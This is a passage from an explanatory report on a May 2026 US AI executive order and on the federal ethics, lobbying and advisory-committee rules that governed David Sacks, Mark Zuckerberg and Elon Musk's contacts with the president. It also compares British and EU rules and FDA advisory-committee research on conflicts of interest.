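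Semafor reported that the industry's push succeeded because Musk and others could appeal to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Baasch, who had worked closely with Sacks, was one such ally at the council. There were also reported attempts to get Vance's staff to raise concerns with Trump. Sacks's call could still have been decisive on this account, but it would matter less if Trump's own staff had already raised the same objections, because Sacks may only have confirmed them.

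Scheduling may have contributed too. Four people told Cai and colleagues that the delay was partly due to chief executives who could not come at short notice, and Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reported a similar explanation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta planned to send less senior people. These absences could explain why the ceremony was moved, but not why Trump complained about the text.

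The evidence suggests that Sacks probably stopped the signing that day and that the president was already inclined to listen. It does not show that Sacks changed the policy much. The order came back within two weeks, and the one concession that mattered to industry was already under discussion.

Much of this account rests on anonymous sources. They are the only sources for the call from Sacks, the reassurance he reportedly gave beforehand, the push for 14 days and the meeting on 1 June. Sacks did not respond to Politico's request for comment. Trump's stated reasons and Lehane's support for cooperation are on the record, and the government has published the signed order. The leaked draft matches that order so closely that there is little reason to doubt it. Musk and Meta have confirmed that the calls with Trump took place but dispute their timing, and those two calls probably came too late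 to matter.

The anonymous sources also had reasons to favour particular versions of events. An official surprised by the cancellation might rather blame Sacks than admit misjudging the president. The source who told Axios that Trump hates regulation also called the order "just something doomers wanted", so they had a reason to present the cancellation as Trump's own choice. Several news organisations reported the outside pressure, but some may have spoken to the same people.

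A log of the president's calls on 20 and 21 May would show when Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to him, if he used a phone that the White House logs. It could also confirm the call from Sacks, but not what he said or whether it changed Trump's mind. To learn that, an investigator would need notes of the conversation and messages from 20 May showing whether Trump had read the draft and agreed to sign it. Dated versions of the text, with the name of whoever asked for each change, would show how 90 days was cut to 30.

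## Where the ethics rules stop

David Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk were in different legal positions when they spoke to President Trump about the AI order in May 2026. Sacks had left his White House post in March but co-chaired a presidential advisory council. Zuckerberg ran Meta and sat on the same council. Musk ran an AI company and had left a temporary government job almost a year earlier. American ethics law has separate rules for serving officials, temporary appointees, former officials and paid lobbyists. Someone in none of these categories can legally say almost anything to a president in private, though offering a bribe is still a crime.

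### Officials with a financial interest

The central conflict-of-interest law is section 208 of Title 18, the federal criminal code. It bars executive branch officials from participating "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they knowingly have a financial interest. The interests of a spouse, minor child, business partner or outside employer also count, as do those of a company with which the official is negotiating a job. Giving advice counts as participation, so an NSA analyst whose husband held a large stake in OpenAI could commit a crime by advising on whether GPT-5.6 was a covered frontier model. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five years for a wilful violation.

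Most officials comply by selling the asset or withdrawing from the matter, which is called recusal. An official can instead get a waiver, which is written permission to take part despite the interest. Whoever is responsible for the official's appointment can grant one after deciding that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of the official's work. A temporary appointee on an advisory committee can get one if the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict. Anyone can ask for a copy of a waiver, though agencies may withhold parts of it. Sacks received waivers in 2025, when he was the White House's AI adviser.

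Section 208 does not apply to the president or vice president. The Justice Department had argued since the 1970s that a president who had to withdraw from decisions could not carry out his constitutional duties, and in 1989 Congress wrote the exemption into section 202 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. A president with shares in one lab could therefore ask its rival to delay a model without violating section 208, while a National Cyber Director with the same shares could not.

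The section also does not apply to outsiders who call officials. It restricts what officials do when their own interests are involved, so it does not cover a founder who asks for a favour.

### Representing a company while in office

Sections 203 and 205 of the U.S. Code bar serving officials from representing others before the federal government. Section 203 prohibits them from accepting pay for such representation in a matter where the United States has a direct and substantial interest. Section 205 prohibits them from acting as anyone's agent or attorney before the government, even for free.

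Both sections are much weaker for special government employees (SGEs), whom the government appoints, with or without pay, to serve for at most 130 days in any 365-day period. An SGE may not take money to represent a company in a matter involving specific parties if the SGE worked on that matter for the government. Once an SGE has served in an agency for more than 60 days in the past year, the ban also covers every other matter involving specific parties that is pending there.

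Suppose a lab's researcher spends 40 days a year at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, and helps to evaluate one model. Section 203 would bar her from taking money to argue with the centre about that model's results, but she could still be paid to argue about a different model or for weaker tests for every lab. She could also keep her lab salary throughout, because section 209, which bars private pay for government work, exempts special government employees.

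The rules may also not cover calls to the president. Sections 203 and 205 cover representation before a department, agency, court or "officer", and section 202 excludes the president from the definition of "officer". Congress closed this gap for former officials by adding the president and vice president to the people they may not contact, but sections 203 and 205 have no such clause. A prosecutor could argue that the sections still apply because a call to the president is really an approach to the White House as an institution.

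### After leaving office

Section 207 of the U.S. Code restricts former officials. It has four main bans on contacting the government for someone else with the intent to influence it:

- A permanent ban covers any matter involving specific parties in which the former official participated personally and substantially.
- A two-year ban covers matters with specific parties that were pending under the person's official responsibility during their last year, even if they did no work on them.
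- Senior officials may not contact their own former agency for one year about any matter on which they seek official action.
- Very senior officials, such as the vice president and cabinet secretaries, may not contact their former agency or high-ranking appointees anywhere in the executive branch for two years.

The one-year ban covers senior officials, and seniority depends mainly on pay. In 2025 the ban applied to officials with salaries of about $195,000 or more, and also to people in certain White House posts. It exempts special government employees who served fewer than 60 days in their last year of service.

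All four bans cover only communications and appearances, so a former official can join a lab the day after leaving government and tell its staff whom to call and what to say. (Separate bans cover helping foreign governments and using inside information about trade or treaty talks.) Former officials may also speak for themselves, even when a company would benefit. Under the ethics regulations, someone who phones an old colleague acts on a company's behalf only if the company agreed to the call and had some control over it, or if the caller is formally its agent or attorney.

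Another exception allows former officials to supply purely scientific or technological information under procedures that the agency accepts. This makes sense for frontier AI, because a former government tester who now works at a lab may be the best person to explain a strange result. It also requires someone to judge when explaining a test becomes arguing for a release.

The one-year lobbying ban on former senior officials covers only the agency they worked for, and decisions about models have been moving between agencies. A senior Commerce official who leaves CAISI may not lobby Commerce for a year but could contact the White House about a new model immediately. A senior aide who leaves the White House faces a broader ban. It covers the whole Executive Office of the President, which the government may not divide into separate agencies for this purpose, as it can a large department.

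### General policy and decisions about one model

Section 208 applies to a "particular matter", which federal ethics regulations define as one focused on specific people or on a discrete and identifiable class of people. Safety standards for trucks on interstate highways qualify, but a change in how businesses in general calculate depreciation for tax does not. Justice Department lawyers reviewed the law's history and concluded that Congress had not meant the word "particular" to limit the law by the number of parties affected. They conceded that the proceedings named in section 208, such as contracts and arrests, suggest a limited group.

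The permanent and two-year bans in section 207 have a further condition, that the matter involved specific parties while the official was working on it or responsible for it. Sections 203 and 205 have a similar condition for SGEs. This makes a large difference to decisions about AI:

| Decision | Particular matter under section 208? | Specific parties? |
|---|---|---|
| A national strategy on AI, schools and jobs | No | No |
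| A 30-day testing period for all covered frontier models | Probably | No |
| The secret threshold for covered models | Probably | No |
| Whether GPT-5.6 is a covered frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Whether a certain bank becomes a trusted partner | Yes | Yes |

The two "probably" entries depend on the fact that only a few companies build frontier models. These companies are an identifiable class, as trucking companies are, so an official with a stake in one of them should stay out of decisions about the testing period. The order of 2 June 2026 is harder to classify as a whole because it also dealt with prosecutors' priorities and a clearinghouse for software flaws. An official who wants to take part in such an order has a reason to call it broad policy.

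Former officials have more freedom. An official who helped write the June order could leave government and immediately lobby for a higher threshold, unless one of the bans for senior officials applied. But anyone who worked on the request to delay GPT-5.6 could probably never contact the government about that request on OpenAI's behalf.

Even a permanent ban may not last long in practice. Ethics officials decide whether two matters are the same by comparing the facts, the issues, the parties and the time that has passed. OpenAI's next model release would involve the same company but new test results and perhaps different dangers, so it might well be a new matter. If a lab releases a model every few months, each release could be a new matter that the ban on its former overseers doesn't cover.

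There is a reasonable case for treating general policy more leniently. If owning shares disqualified officials from working on any broad rule, the government would struggle to staff its economic agencies. Experts would also be reluctant to serve if they were then banned for life from discussing any policy they had worked on. This argument is weaker in an industry where a "general" rule affects six companies, and each can estimate fairly closely what a longer testing period would cost it.

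### When an informal adviser becomes an employee

Sections 205, 207 and 208 apply only to people who are or have been government officers or employees. Section 203 also forbids outsiders to pay an official for representing someone before the government, but it does not limit what outsiders may tell officials. The Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, confirmed in a 2005 opinion that the ethics laws and standards of conduct it examined apply only to officers and employees. The criminal code does not define "employee", so the office borrows a test from civil service law. The Congressional Research Service's *Advising the President* describes the same approach. A person is normally an employee if:

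- a federal official appointed them;
- they perform a federal function under legal authority;
- a federal official supervises them.

The Justice Department's *Conflict of Interest* (1977) had applied this test to "Mr. A", a friend of President Carter who spoke to him by telephone almost every day about a wide range of policies. Nobody had appointed Mr. A, his advice did not seem to be a federal function, and their relationship rested on mutual respect rather than assigned duties. The office concluded that these conversations did not make him an employee. It did not think their frequency mattered much, since the president's wife might also discuss government with him every day without becoming an SGE.

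Mr. A had also taken on a project about "a current social issue". He called and chaired meetings of staff from several agencies and took considerable responsibility for coordinating the administration's work. The office decided that this was government work, presumably under the president's direction, and that Mr. A needed a formal appointment and an oath of office for it. The conflict-of-interest laws would therefore apply to his work on the project but not to his other conversations with Carter, in which he could remain a private friend.

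Under the opinion, an adviser may still count as an employee if the parties left out a formal appointment to avoid the conflict-of-interest laws. But investigators would have to prove that motive, which is difficult when only the adviser and the president know it.

Other signs can help in doubtful cases. The Office of Government Ethics' *Determining Who is Considered a Special Government Employee* (1981) mentions taking an oath, receiving pay or expenses, speaking for an agency and having a government office. The 1977 opinion quotes the legal scholar Bayless Manning, who would also have asked whether officials often sought the person's advice and met with the person during office hours.

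These signs are good for identifying people who do a government job without the title, but much worse for measuring influence. An adviser with a desk and a badge might spend months on a report that nobody reads, while a friend with the president's mobile number might stop an order within hours. Still, it is hard to see how a test based on influence would work, because it would cover spouses, old friends and clergy, and a president might reasonably want to talk to them without requiring them to file financial disclosures.

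### Lobbying disclosure and advisory committees

Two other laws deal with outsiders directly. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbyists' employers to register and file quarterly reports. It covers contacts with the president, White House staff, senior agency officials and Congress, and an executive order is among the subjects that count. So a call to the president about AI testing can be a lobbying contact. The caller is a lobbyist, however, only if all of the following are true:

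- a client or employer pays for the caller's services;
- those services include more than one lobbying contact;
- lobbying, including preparation, takes up at least 20% of the time the caller spends working for that client over three months.

A chief executive who works 60 hours a week would have to spend at least 12 of them on lobbying to count as a lobbyist. An investor who calls officials on his own behalf does not count as one, because he has no client. Since 2025, a lobbying firm has also not needed to register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less in a quarter, and a company with its own lobbyists has been exempt if it spends $16,000 or less on lobbying in a quarter.

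Large AI companies spend far more than this and do register. Their reports list the issues, the lobbyists, and the agencies or houses of Congress they contacted, but not the names of officials, the dates or what anyone said. A report could show that a company lobbied the White House about AI between April and June without revealing anything about a call on 21 May.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) applies to advisory groups that the president or an agency sets up with outside members. Such a group normally needs a charter, a balanced membership, minutes and public notice of its meetings. Groups made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees are exempt. Two decisions by the federal appeals court in Washington have made it easier for officials to consult outsiders without triggering the act.

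The first, *Association of American Physicians and Surgeons v. Clinton* (1993), concerned Hillary Clinton's task force on health care. All its other members were officials, and doctors' groups argued that the task force was an advisory committee because she held no government job. The court ruled that she was in effect an officer or employee under FACA, partly because Congress had given the president's spouse staff to help with the president's duties, so the task force was exempt. But it also ruled that a consultant who regularly attended the task force's working groups and participated fully might count as a member, and it sent the case back for more facts.

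The plaintiffs in *In re Cheney* (2005), the Sierra Club and Judicial Watch, argued that energy lobbyists had become members in practice of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy policy group, which officially consisted only of federal officials. The argument helped them at first, but the full appeals court rejected it. The court held that an outsider is a member only if the president has given that person a vote or, in a group that works by consensus, a veto. Someone who attends every meeting and persuades everyone there is still not a member without a vote or veto. The judges chose this narrow reading partly to avoid interfering with a president's ability to seek advice in private.

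After *Cheney*, officials choosing trusted partners for a new model could invite the lab, its investors and several banks to each meeting without public notice, as long as the officials kept the final decision to themselves. FACA also does not normally apply when an official consults people one by one, because they do not give advice as a group. Calling ten lab executives separately is therefore legally simpler than meeting them together, although in a joint meeting they could correct each other.

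Even a formal advisory committee can do some of its work in private. Trump's order creating the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) allows the council, in consultation with its co-chairs, to set up subcommittees and ad hoc groups that give it preliminary information (Federal Register, 2025). FACA's rules on open meetings generally do not cover subcommittees that report only to their parent committee. The co-chairs may also request security clearances so that members can advise on classified subjects, which could in principle include the threshold for covered frontier models. The order leaves open whether FACA applies to the council at all, because it assigns duties under the act only "insofar as" the act may apply.

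FACA's balance requirement is also hard to enforce. The Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026) found only one scientist among the council's first 13 appointees, who include Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the investor Marc Andreessen.

### The rules by role

An "industry representative" in the table below is a committee member whom the government appoints to speak for a company or trade group. Ethics officials distinguish them from SGEs, who are supposed to give independent judgement. Representatives are expected to be partial, so the conflict-of-interest laws do not cover them. The table leaves out section 203's ban on paying an official to represent someone, because that ban applies to everyone.

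| Role | Financial conflicts (208) | Representing others while serving (203, 205) | Contacts after leaving (207) | Lobbying Disclosure Act | FACA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time official | Covered, except the president and vice president | Covered | Covered after leaving | Official duties exempt | Groups of full-time officials exempt |
| SGE | Covered | Only some matters with specific parties | Covered; one-year ban needs 60 days' service and senior pay or post | Official duties exempt | Covered as a committee member |
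| Industry representative on a committee | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Committee work exempt | Covered |
| Informal adviser | Not covered, unless doing government work | Not covered, with the same exception | Not covered | Only if a paid lobbyist | Not covered when advising alone |
| Former official | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Only if a paid lobbyist | Not covered when advising alone |
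| Company executive | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Only if lobbying takes 20% of working time | Not covered without a committee seat |
| Donor | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Only if a paid lobbyist | Not covered without a committee seat |

One person can fit several rows. The rule that applies then depends on which role the person was acting in, and people seldom state their role at the start of a phone call.

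### The three callers of May 2026

David Sacks's formal status is the hardest to determine. According to Public Citizen, he and Musk had both been special government employees. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) named him co-chair of PCAST in March, around the time he left his other post. Axios still described him as an "AI adviser" on the day Trump cancelled the signing.

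If Sacks was an SGE through PCAST and called the president as its co-chair, section 208 applied to the call. It would then matter whether the order affected his investments, whether it was a particular matter and whether he had a valid waiver for his new role. If he called as a private citizen, section 208 did not apply, because it covers only what people do "as a Government officer or employee".

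The bans on former officials probably did not prohibit his call either. The permanent and two-year bans did not apply because the draft order named no specific parties. The one-year ban would apply only if he had held a senior enough post and made the call on someone else's behalf. Fortune (2026) called his intervention a "last-ditch lobbying effort", which is fair in the everyday sense of the term. Legally, it was lobbying only if someone was paying him to do it, and no public evidence shows that anyone was.

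Under the 1977 opinion, Mr. A's daily conversations with Carter did not require a government appointment. Sacks's phone call resembles those conversations. Joining the officials' meeting on 1 June was closer to government work, but Mr. A did much more when he chaired several meetings and coordinated the policy.

**Mark Zuckerberg** was a member of PCAST and had an obvious financial interest in the order. The order that created PCAST does not specify whether members are SGEs. It provides for their travel expenses as people "serving intermittently in the government service", which suggests that they are, but it also refers to "representatives" from outside government. His status may not matter much, because section 208 did not apply if he spoke as Meta's chief executive rather than as an official. Even if he was an SGE, sections 203 and 205 would restrict him only in matters involving specific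 parties. Meta reports its lobbying, but it need not report his calls unless he personally qualifies as a lobbyist.

The result would change if Zuckerberg called about one specific model. Suppose PCAST had advised on whether the government should ask OpenAI to delay a release, and he had taken part as a special government employee. Section 208 would have applied to that advice, because delaying a rival's release could benefit Meta. Section 205 could also have stopped him from later representing Meta before an agency on the same request.

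Trump left both **Elon Musk** and Sam Altman off PCAST, as Goldman (2026) noted in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*. Musk had, however, been an SGE in Trump's White House until the end of May 2025. If the one-year ban for senior officials applied to him, it still had about nine days left when he spoke to Trump on or around 21 May 2026, and the ban covers contact with the president. But Musk probably did not meet its pay threshold, because the White House had said he took no salary. He also denies having influenced the decision. The conversation might have been a crime if he had been paid a senior official's salary and had spoken to Trump on his company's behalf to get the order changed.

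On the public evidence, none of the three clearly broke a law. A firmer answer about Sacks and Zuckerberg would require their appointment papers, any waivers, and an account of whether they made their calls as advisers or as businessmen.

### Britain and the European Union

British rules, most of which are not criminal laws, leave similar gaps. Under the Ministerial Code, ministers must avoid conflicts of interest, and the prime minister decides the penalty for a breach. For two years after leaving office, ministers and the most senior civil servants must seek advice before taking outside jobs, and the usual condition is that they do not lobby the government during that time.

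The watchdog that gave this advice, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), had no power to punish anyone who ignored it. The government abolished ACOBA in October 2025 and gave cases about ministers to the prime minister's Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards and cases about senior civil servants to the Civil Service Commission. Former ministers who seriously break the rules can now be asked to repay their severance money, normally three months' ministerial salary, which an AI company could easily cover.

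Britain's statutory lobbying register is narrower than the American one. Under a 2014 act, only consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants for paying clients have to register. A lab's own chief executive and policy staff do not have to, however much time they spend lobbying.

David Cameron's work for the finance company Greensill Capital illustrates both gaps. In 2020 the former prime minister sent ministers and officials dozens of messages asking them to give the company access to a pandemic loan scheme. He had joined Greensill just over two years after leaving office, so he did not need to seek ACOBA's advice. The lobbying registrar found that he did not need to register either, because he was an employee, not a consultant. The Treasury refused the main request. The public learned of the messages only later, from journalists and a parliamentary inquiry. A former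 minister could do the same for an AI lab that wanted favourable treatment from the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models by agreement with the companies.

The European Commission publishes more about its contact with lobbyists. Commissioners and their close advisers already had to publish their meetings with lobbyists and meet only those on the EU's Transparency Register, and since 2025 the Commission's managers have had to do the same. Former commissioners may not lobby the Commission on their old portfolios for two years, or three for a former president. Former senior officials are in principle banned for 12 months from lobbying on matters they handled in their last three years of service.

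The register's rules exclude spontaneous encounters and purely private or social meetings, so a conversation at a conference dinner can go unpublished. They also exclude meetings held as part of a formal administrative procedure. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. If it opened proceedings about one model, its meetings with the developer might go into a case file without appearing on the public list. Outsiders may therefore find it easier to see who lobbied on the rules for all models than who argued about a particular one. Technical staff below management rank, who are likely to do much of the testing, do not have to publish their meetings.

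## Part-time advisers

David Sacks was the White House's lead adviser on AI from January 2025 to March 2026 while also a partner in a venture capital firm. He could hold both jobs because he was a special government employee (SGE), limited to 130 days' service a year. The category suits a cardiologist who spends a few days a year judging heart drugs for the government. Sacks had a much larger job, which included co-writing the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and advising on policy for the whole industry.

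In a letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited press reports that Trump's team had created the role for Sacks, then scaled it back because he did not want to leave his firm, Craft Ventures, or work for the government full-time (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). Sacks wrote on X that he would split his time equally between Washington and Silicon Valley.

### Days, disclosure forms and waivers

An agency classes someone as an SGE at the time of appointment, by estimating how many days the person will work over the coming year. Other limits in ethics law depend instead on days actually worked, according to guidance from the Office of Government Ethics. An appointee who unexpectedly works more than 130 days therefore remains an SGE for the rest of the year, provided that the agency made the estimate in good faith.

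A day counts if the government pays for it or if the adviser does more than trivial work. Part of a day counts as a full one, under a Justice Department opinion that the Office of Government Ethics summarises. An adviser in California who spends an hour on the phone about a model's release uses up a day, just as he would by spending the day at the White House. In practice, SGEs mostly keep their own count. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, complains that nothing forces out those who overstay.

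SGEs who serve for less than 60 days normally give their agency's ethics officials a confidential form that lists their assets and outside jobs, but not what the assets are worth. Those who serve longer in a senior enough post must file a public report, which gives values in broad ranges. Warren wrote in May 2025 that Sacks's form was not public, and she asked the ethics office to seek his consent to release it.

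The White House counsel decides on waivers for White House staff whose investments conflict with their work, after consulting the Office of Government Ethics, which has no veto. In Sacks's case the counsel, David Warrington, wrote that the decision was "within the sound discretion of the agency", meaning the White House. The office was also in a poor position to object because, as The Lever reported, Trump had fired its director a month earlier.

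### What Sacks sold and kept

Warrington signed the first waiver, which concerned cryptocurrency, the other half of Sacks's job, on 5 March 2025. According to NBC New York, Warrington's memo recorded that Sacks and Craft had sold over $200 million of crypto investments before Sacks started, of which at least $85 million was Sacks's own. Sacks kept some stakes in private crypto companies, and these stakes are hard to sell quickly. Fortune (2025) put the two largest, in BitGo and Lightning Labs, at about 2.5% and 1.1% of his total assets.

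His private crypto holdings totaled less than 3.8% of his investments. Warrington concluded that they were "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the integrity of his work, which is the test in the conflict-of-interest law.

A small percentage of a large portfolio can be a lot of money. If Sacks had $500 million invested, 3.8% would be $19 million, more than most officials earn in a lifetime, though someone with $500 million may care less about $19 million than a civil servant cares about $50,000. Warren asked for the total value of his investments because nobody outside the White House can convert the percentage into dollars without it.

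The waiver covered "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". It let Sacks work on rules for all crypto companies, but not on a decision about BitGo alone. An AI adviser with a similar waiver could help decide how long the government may test all frontier models. He would need a different waiver to advise on one lab's model while holding shares in that lab.

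In June 2025, the White House posted a memo about Sacks's AI investments. Axios (2025) reported that he was selling his holdings in companies that build foundational AI models or run very large data centres, such as xAI and Meta. These sales mattered most for release decisions, because an adviser with shares in xAI would gain if the government delayed a rival's model.

On 30 November 2025 the New York Times published an investigation of David Sacks's remaining investments, *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025). It found that his public filings gave neither the value of his remaining stakes in crypto and AI companies nor the dates on which he had sold the others, which made it hard to tell whether he had profited from his government service. It also counted at least 449 remaining stakes in companies with ties to AI. Public Citizen cited that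 number prominently in *David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*, which called for him to resign. In an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2025), the law professor Kathleen Clark spoke of "sham ethics waivers".

Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold "hundreds of millions of dollars" of promising investments and that the job had cost him a lot of money. He also cited approval from the Office of Government Ethics. A White House spokeswoman said he had dealt with potential conflicts and called his insights "an invaluable asset". Friends in the technology industry attacked the Times, and he spent the day of publication resharing their complaints, according to SFGate's *NYT piece on SF tech mogul provokes wave of anger*.

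The two sides mostly disagree about what counts as a conflict. Sacks may well have lost money by selling early and still have kept stakes that his policies helped. The count of 449 is a rough measure, since a great many software start-ups had some tie to AI by 2025. Craft's investments include Replit, an AI coding company that builds its product on other companies' models. Replit has some interest in those models being released quickly, but far less than the labs do. Without the size of each stake, the count can't show whether Sacks had a few large conflicts or hundreds of tiny ones.

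### How many days Sacks worked

On 17 September 2025, Senator Warren's office (2025) released a letter in which eight members of Congress asked Sacks whether he had passed the 130-day limit. They calculated that he would have reached it on 25 July if he had worked every weekday since the inauguration. The letter was dated the 167th business day of the administration. Craft had said that Sacks split his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit, and the White House said he counted only the days he worked as AI and crypto adviser.

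This is just possible. A year has about 250 working days, so someone who works exactly half of them serves 125, five short of the limit. Official calls from California on a few of the other days would use up those five days. Whether he stayed within the limit therefore depends on whether he held meetings or answered emails for the White House while in Silicon Valley. The lawmakers asked about this and requested a list of every day he had served.

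Sacks left the post in late March 2026, though a colleague had reportedly said the previous September that he had "no intention of leaving". *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Sacks's 130 days had run out and that he had not served them consecutively. By the Revolving Door Project's count, 127 more business days had passed since the lawmakers' letter, for a total of about 290. Spread over that period, 130 days of service would be just over two days a week, which is possible for a part-time adviser but light for the person in charge of AI policy.

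The count mattered because only an SGE could have gone on drawing pay from Craft while advising the president.

### The president's science council

Sacks moved directly to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which he co-chairs with Michael Kratsios. The Revolving Door Project, which opposed his appointment, wrote that he had described the move as formalising his influence. In September 2026 he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) still called him a "top Trump adviser on AI".

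The council is supposed to bring in outside experts, who serve without pay. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, listed the first 13:

- **AI developers and investors:** Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.
- **Chips, servers and data centres:** Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD, Michael Dell of Dell, and Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle.
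- **Nuclear energy:** Jacob DeWitte of Oklo and Bob Mumgaard of Commonwealth Fusion Systems.
- **Other fields:** Fred Ehrsam, a co-founder of the crypto exchange Coinbase; David Friedberg, an agricultural technology executive who co-hosts Sacks's podcast; and John Martinis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

Martinis is the only university scientist on the council. In Trump's first term, eight of the 15 members were university scientists and only two were chief executives. The other five were heads of research or chief technology officers in industry. Taylor found a similar pattern under the four other presidents since Clinton. The council can have up to 24 members, so later appointments could change the balance.

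These members have different interests. Nvidia sells chips to most of the labs and gains when they grow, while Meta and Google compete with each other. Nobody on the list works for Anthropic or OpenAI, whose models prompted the review in 2026. If the council discussed whether the government should hold back one of those models, it would hear from Meta and Google, which compete with the model's developer, but not from the developer itself.

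Trump's order leaves it unclear whether PCAST's members are SGEs. If they are, the conflict-of-interest law applies to their council work. But ethics regulations let an SGE on an advisory committee work on a general policy that affects their outside employer, as long as the policy doesn't affect that employer differently from the rest of its industry.

The exception covers conflicts that arise from an adviser's job, but not from shares. Zuckerberg could advise on testing rules that apply to every lab despite running Meta, but he would need a waiver because he owns so much of the company. The public might be able to see that waiver on request, but probably not his disclosure form, since few members of a council like this work anywhere near 60 days a year.

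### The new AI adviser

Trump promised a replacement for Sacks on 19 September 2026, when he wrote on social media that he would appoint an "AI czar" and create an "AI force". By then Sacks held "an external advisory position", according to a CNBC story that ChinaTechNews reposted as *Trump says he will appoint a new AI adviser, without providing details* (2026). Two days later, Curi (2026) reported in *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"* that officials and executives inside and outside the administration had begun competing for the job.

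On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force. The task force is to report to Trump and his chief of staff, and its members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

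Clayton took on AI in addition to a full-time government job, so he has none of the exemptions given to special government employees. He must file a public financial report, and no company may pay him for his government work. These terms are a real change from Sacks's, but they do less to limit outside advice, because the president can still call Sacks and the task force's instructions include reaching out to AI companies.

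### Do conflicted advisers decide differently?

Nobody has measured whether presidential advisers with investments give different advice from those without. The best evidence comes from committees that advise the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on whether to approve drugs. Most of their voting members are outside doctors and scientists who serve as special government employees (SGEs), often with conflict-of-interest waivers. They vote in public after the agency announces their financial ties, so researchers can compare the votes of members with and without ties who heard the same evidence on the same drug.

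Peter Lurie and colleagues at Public Citizen read the agendas and transcripts of 221 meetings of 16 committees between 2001 and 2004 for *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (2006). At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting participant disclosed a conflict. Overall, 28% of members and voting consultants disclosed one, but only 1% of members withdrew.

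Lurie's team compared the ties with the votes at the 76 meetings about a specific product and found a weak relationship for some kinds of tie. Excluding everyone with a conflict would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at most meetings but would not have reversed the result at any of them. This finding is somewhat more credible because it was awkward for Public Citizen, which wanted stricter rules.

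Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. It separated members with ties only to the company whose drug was under review from members who also had ties to its competitors. Its results are odds ratios, which compare the odds that a member with ties voted for the company with the odds for members without ties. The last column below shows what each ratio would mean if a member without ties had an even chance of voting for the company.

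| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Chance of a favourable vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| The company and its competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | 54% |
| The company only | 1.49 | 60% |
| A seat on an advisory board for the company only | 4.97 | 83% |

The advisory board result is less certain than the others because it rests on fewer people. The study also can't show that the ties caused the votes, since a company may invite a doctor onto its board because she already believes in its drug and would have voted for it anyway. Still, if favourable doctors were simply more likely to attract industry money, one might expect those with ties to several companies to vote favourably too, and they did not clearly do so.

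Disclosure before a meeting also misses later payments. *Hidden Conflicts?* (Charles Piller, *Science*, 2018) used a federal database of industry payments to check the 107 doctors who had voted on 28 drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2014. Over almost four years, 40 of the doctors received more than $10,000 in earnings or research support from the makers of those drugs or from competitors, and 26 of the 40 received more than $100,000.

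These payments are weaker evidence of bias than they may appear. Companies want to work with leading specialists, and the FDA picks its advisers from the same small group, so many of the doctors would have been paid however they voted. Piller did not compare advisers who voted for a drug with those who voted against it. But his investigation does show that an adviser with no industry ties on the day of the vote may have good reason to expect some later.

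### From committee votes to private advice

A drug committee dilutes the influence of each member. If three members of an 11-person committee have a tie that makes each of them ten percentage points more likely to vote yes, this adds only 0.3 of a yes vote on average, which will rarely change the result. If a president instead relies on one adviser with the same tie, the decision itself becomes ten points more likely to be yes. Lurie's finding that no result would have changed is therefore little reassurance about private advice, even if a conflict affects an adviser no more than it affects a doctor on a committee.

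Committee members also hear the FDA's own scientists, read the same documents and have to defend their views in front of colleagues. An adviser on the phone can leave out a weak point without anyone noticing. These differences suggest that private advice is more open to bias, though nobody has tested this inference.

The finding about ties to several companies is harder to apply to AI. Someone with money in many competing drug companies has no clear interest in one company's drug, and an investor with small stakes in every lab might likewise be fairly neutral about whether OpenAI or Google should release first. But if the question is whether all labs should face a 90-day review, his stakes no longer offset each other, because they all give him the same interest. Sacks's crypto waiver allowed him to work on this kind of general question, and the order he called Trump about was also a general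 policy.

The FDA chooses advisers for their relevant expertise, while presidents often choose people who agree with them. Sacks has argued consistently against new AI regulation, and he may have invested in AI because he is optimistic about it. He might have given the same advice without any investments in the industry. If so, selling them would remove a reason for distrust but would not change the advice the president received.

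### The shortage of experts

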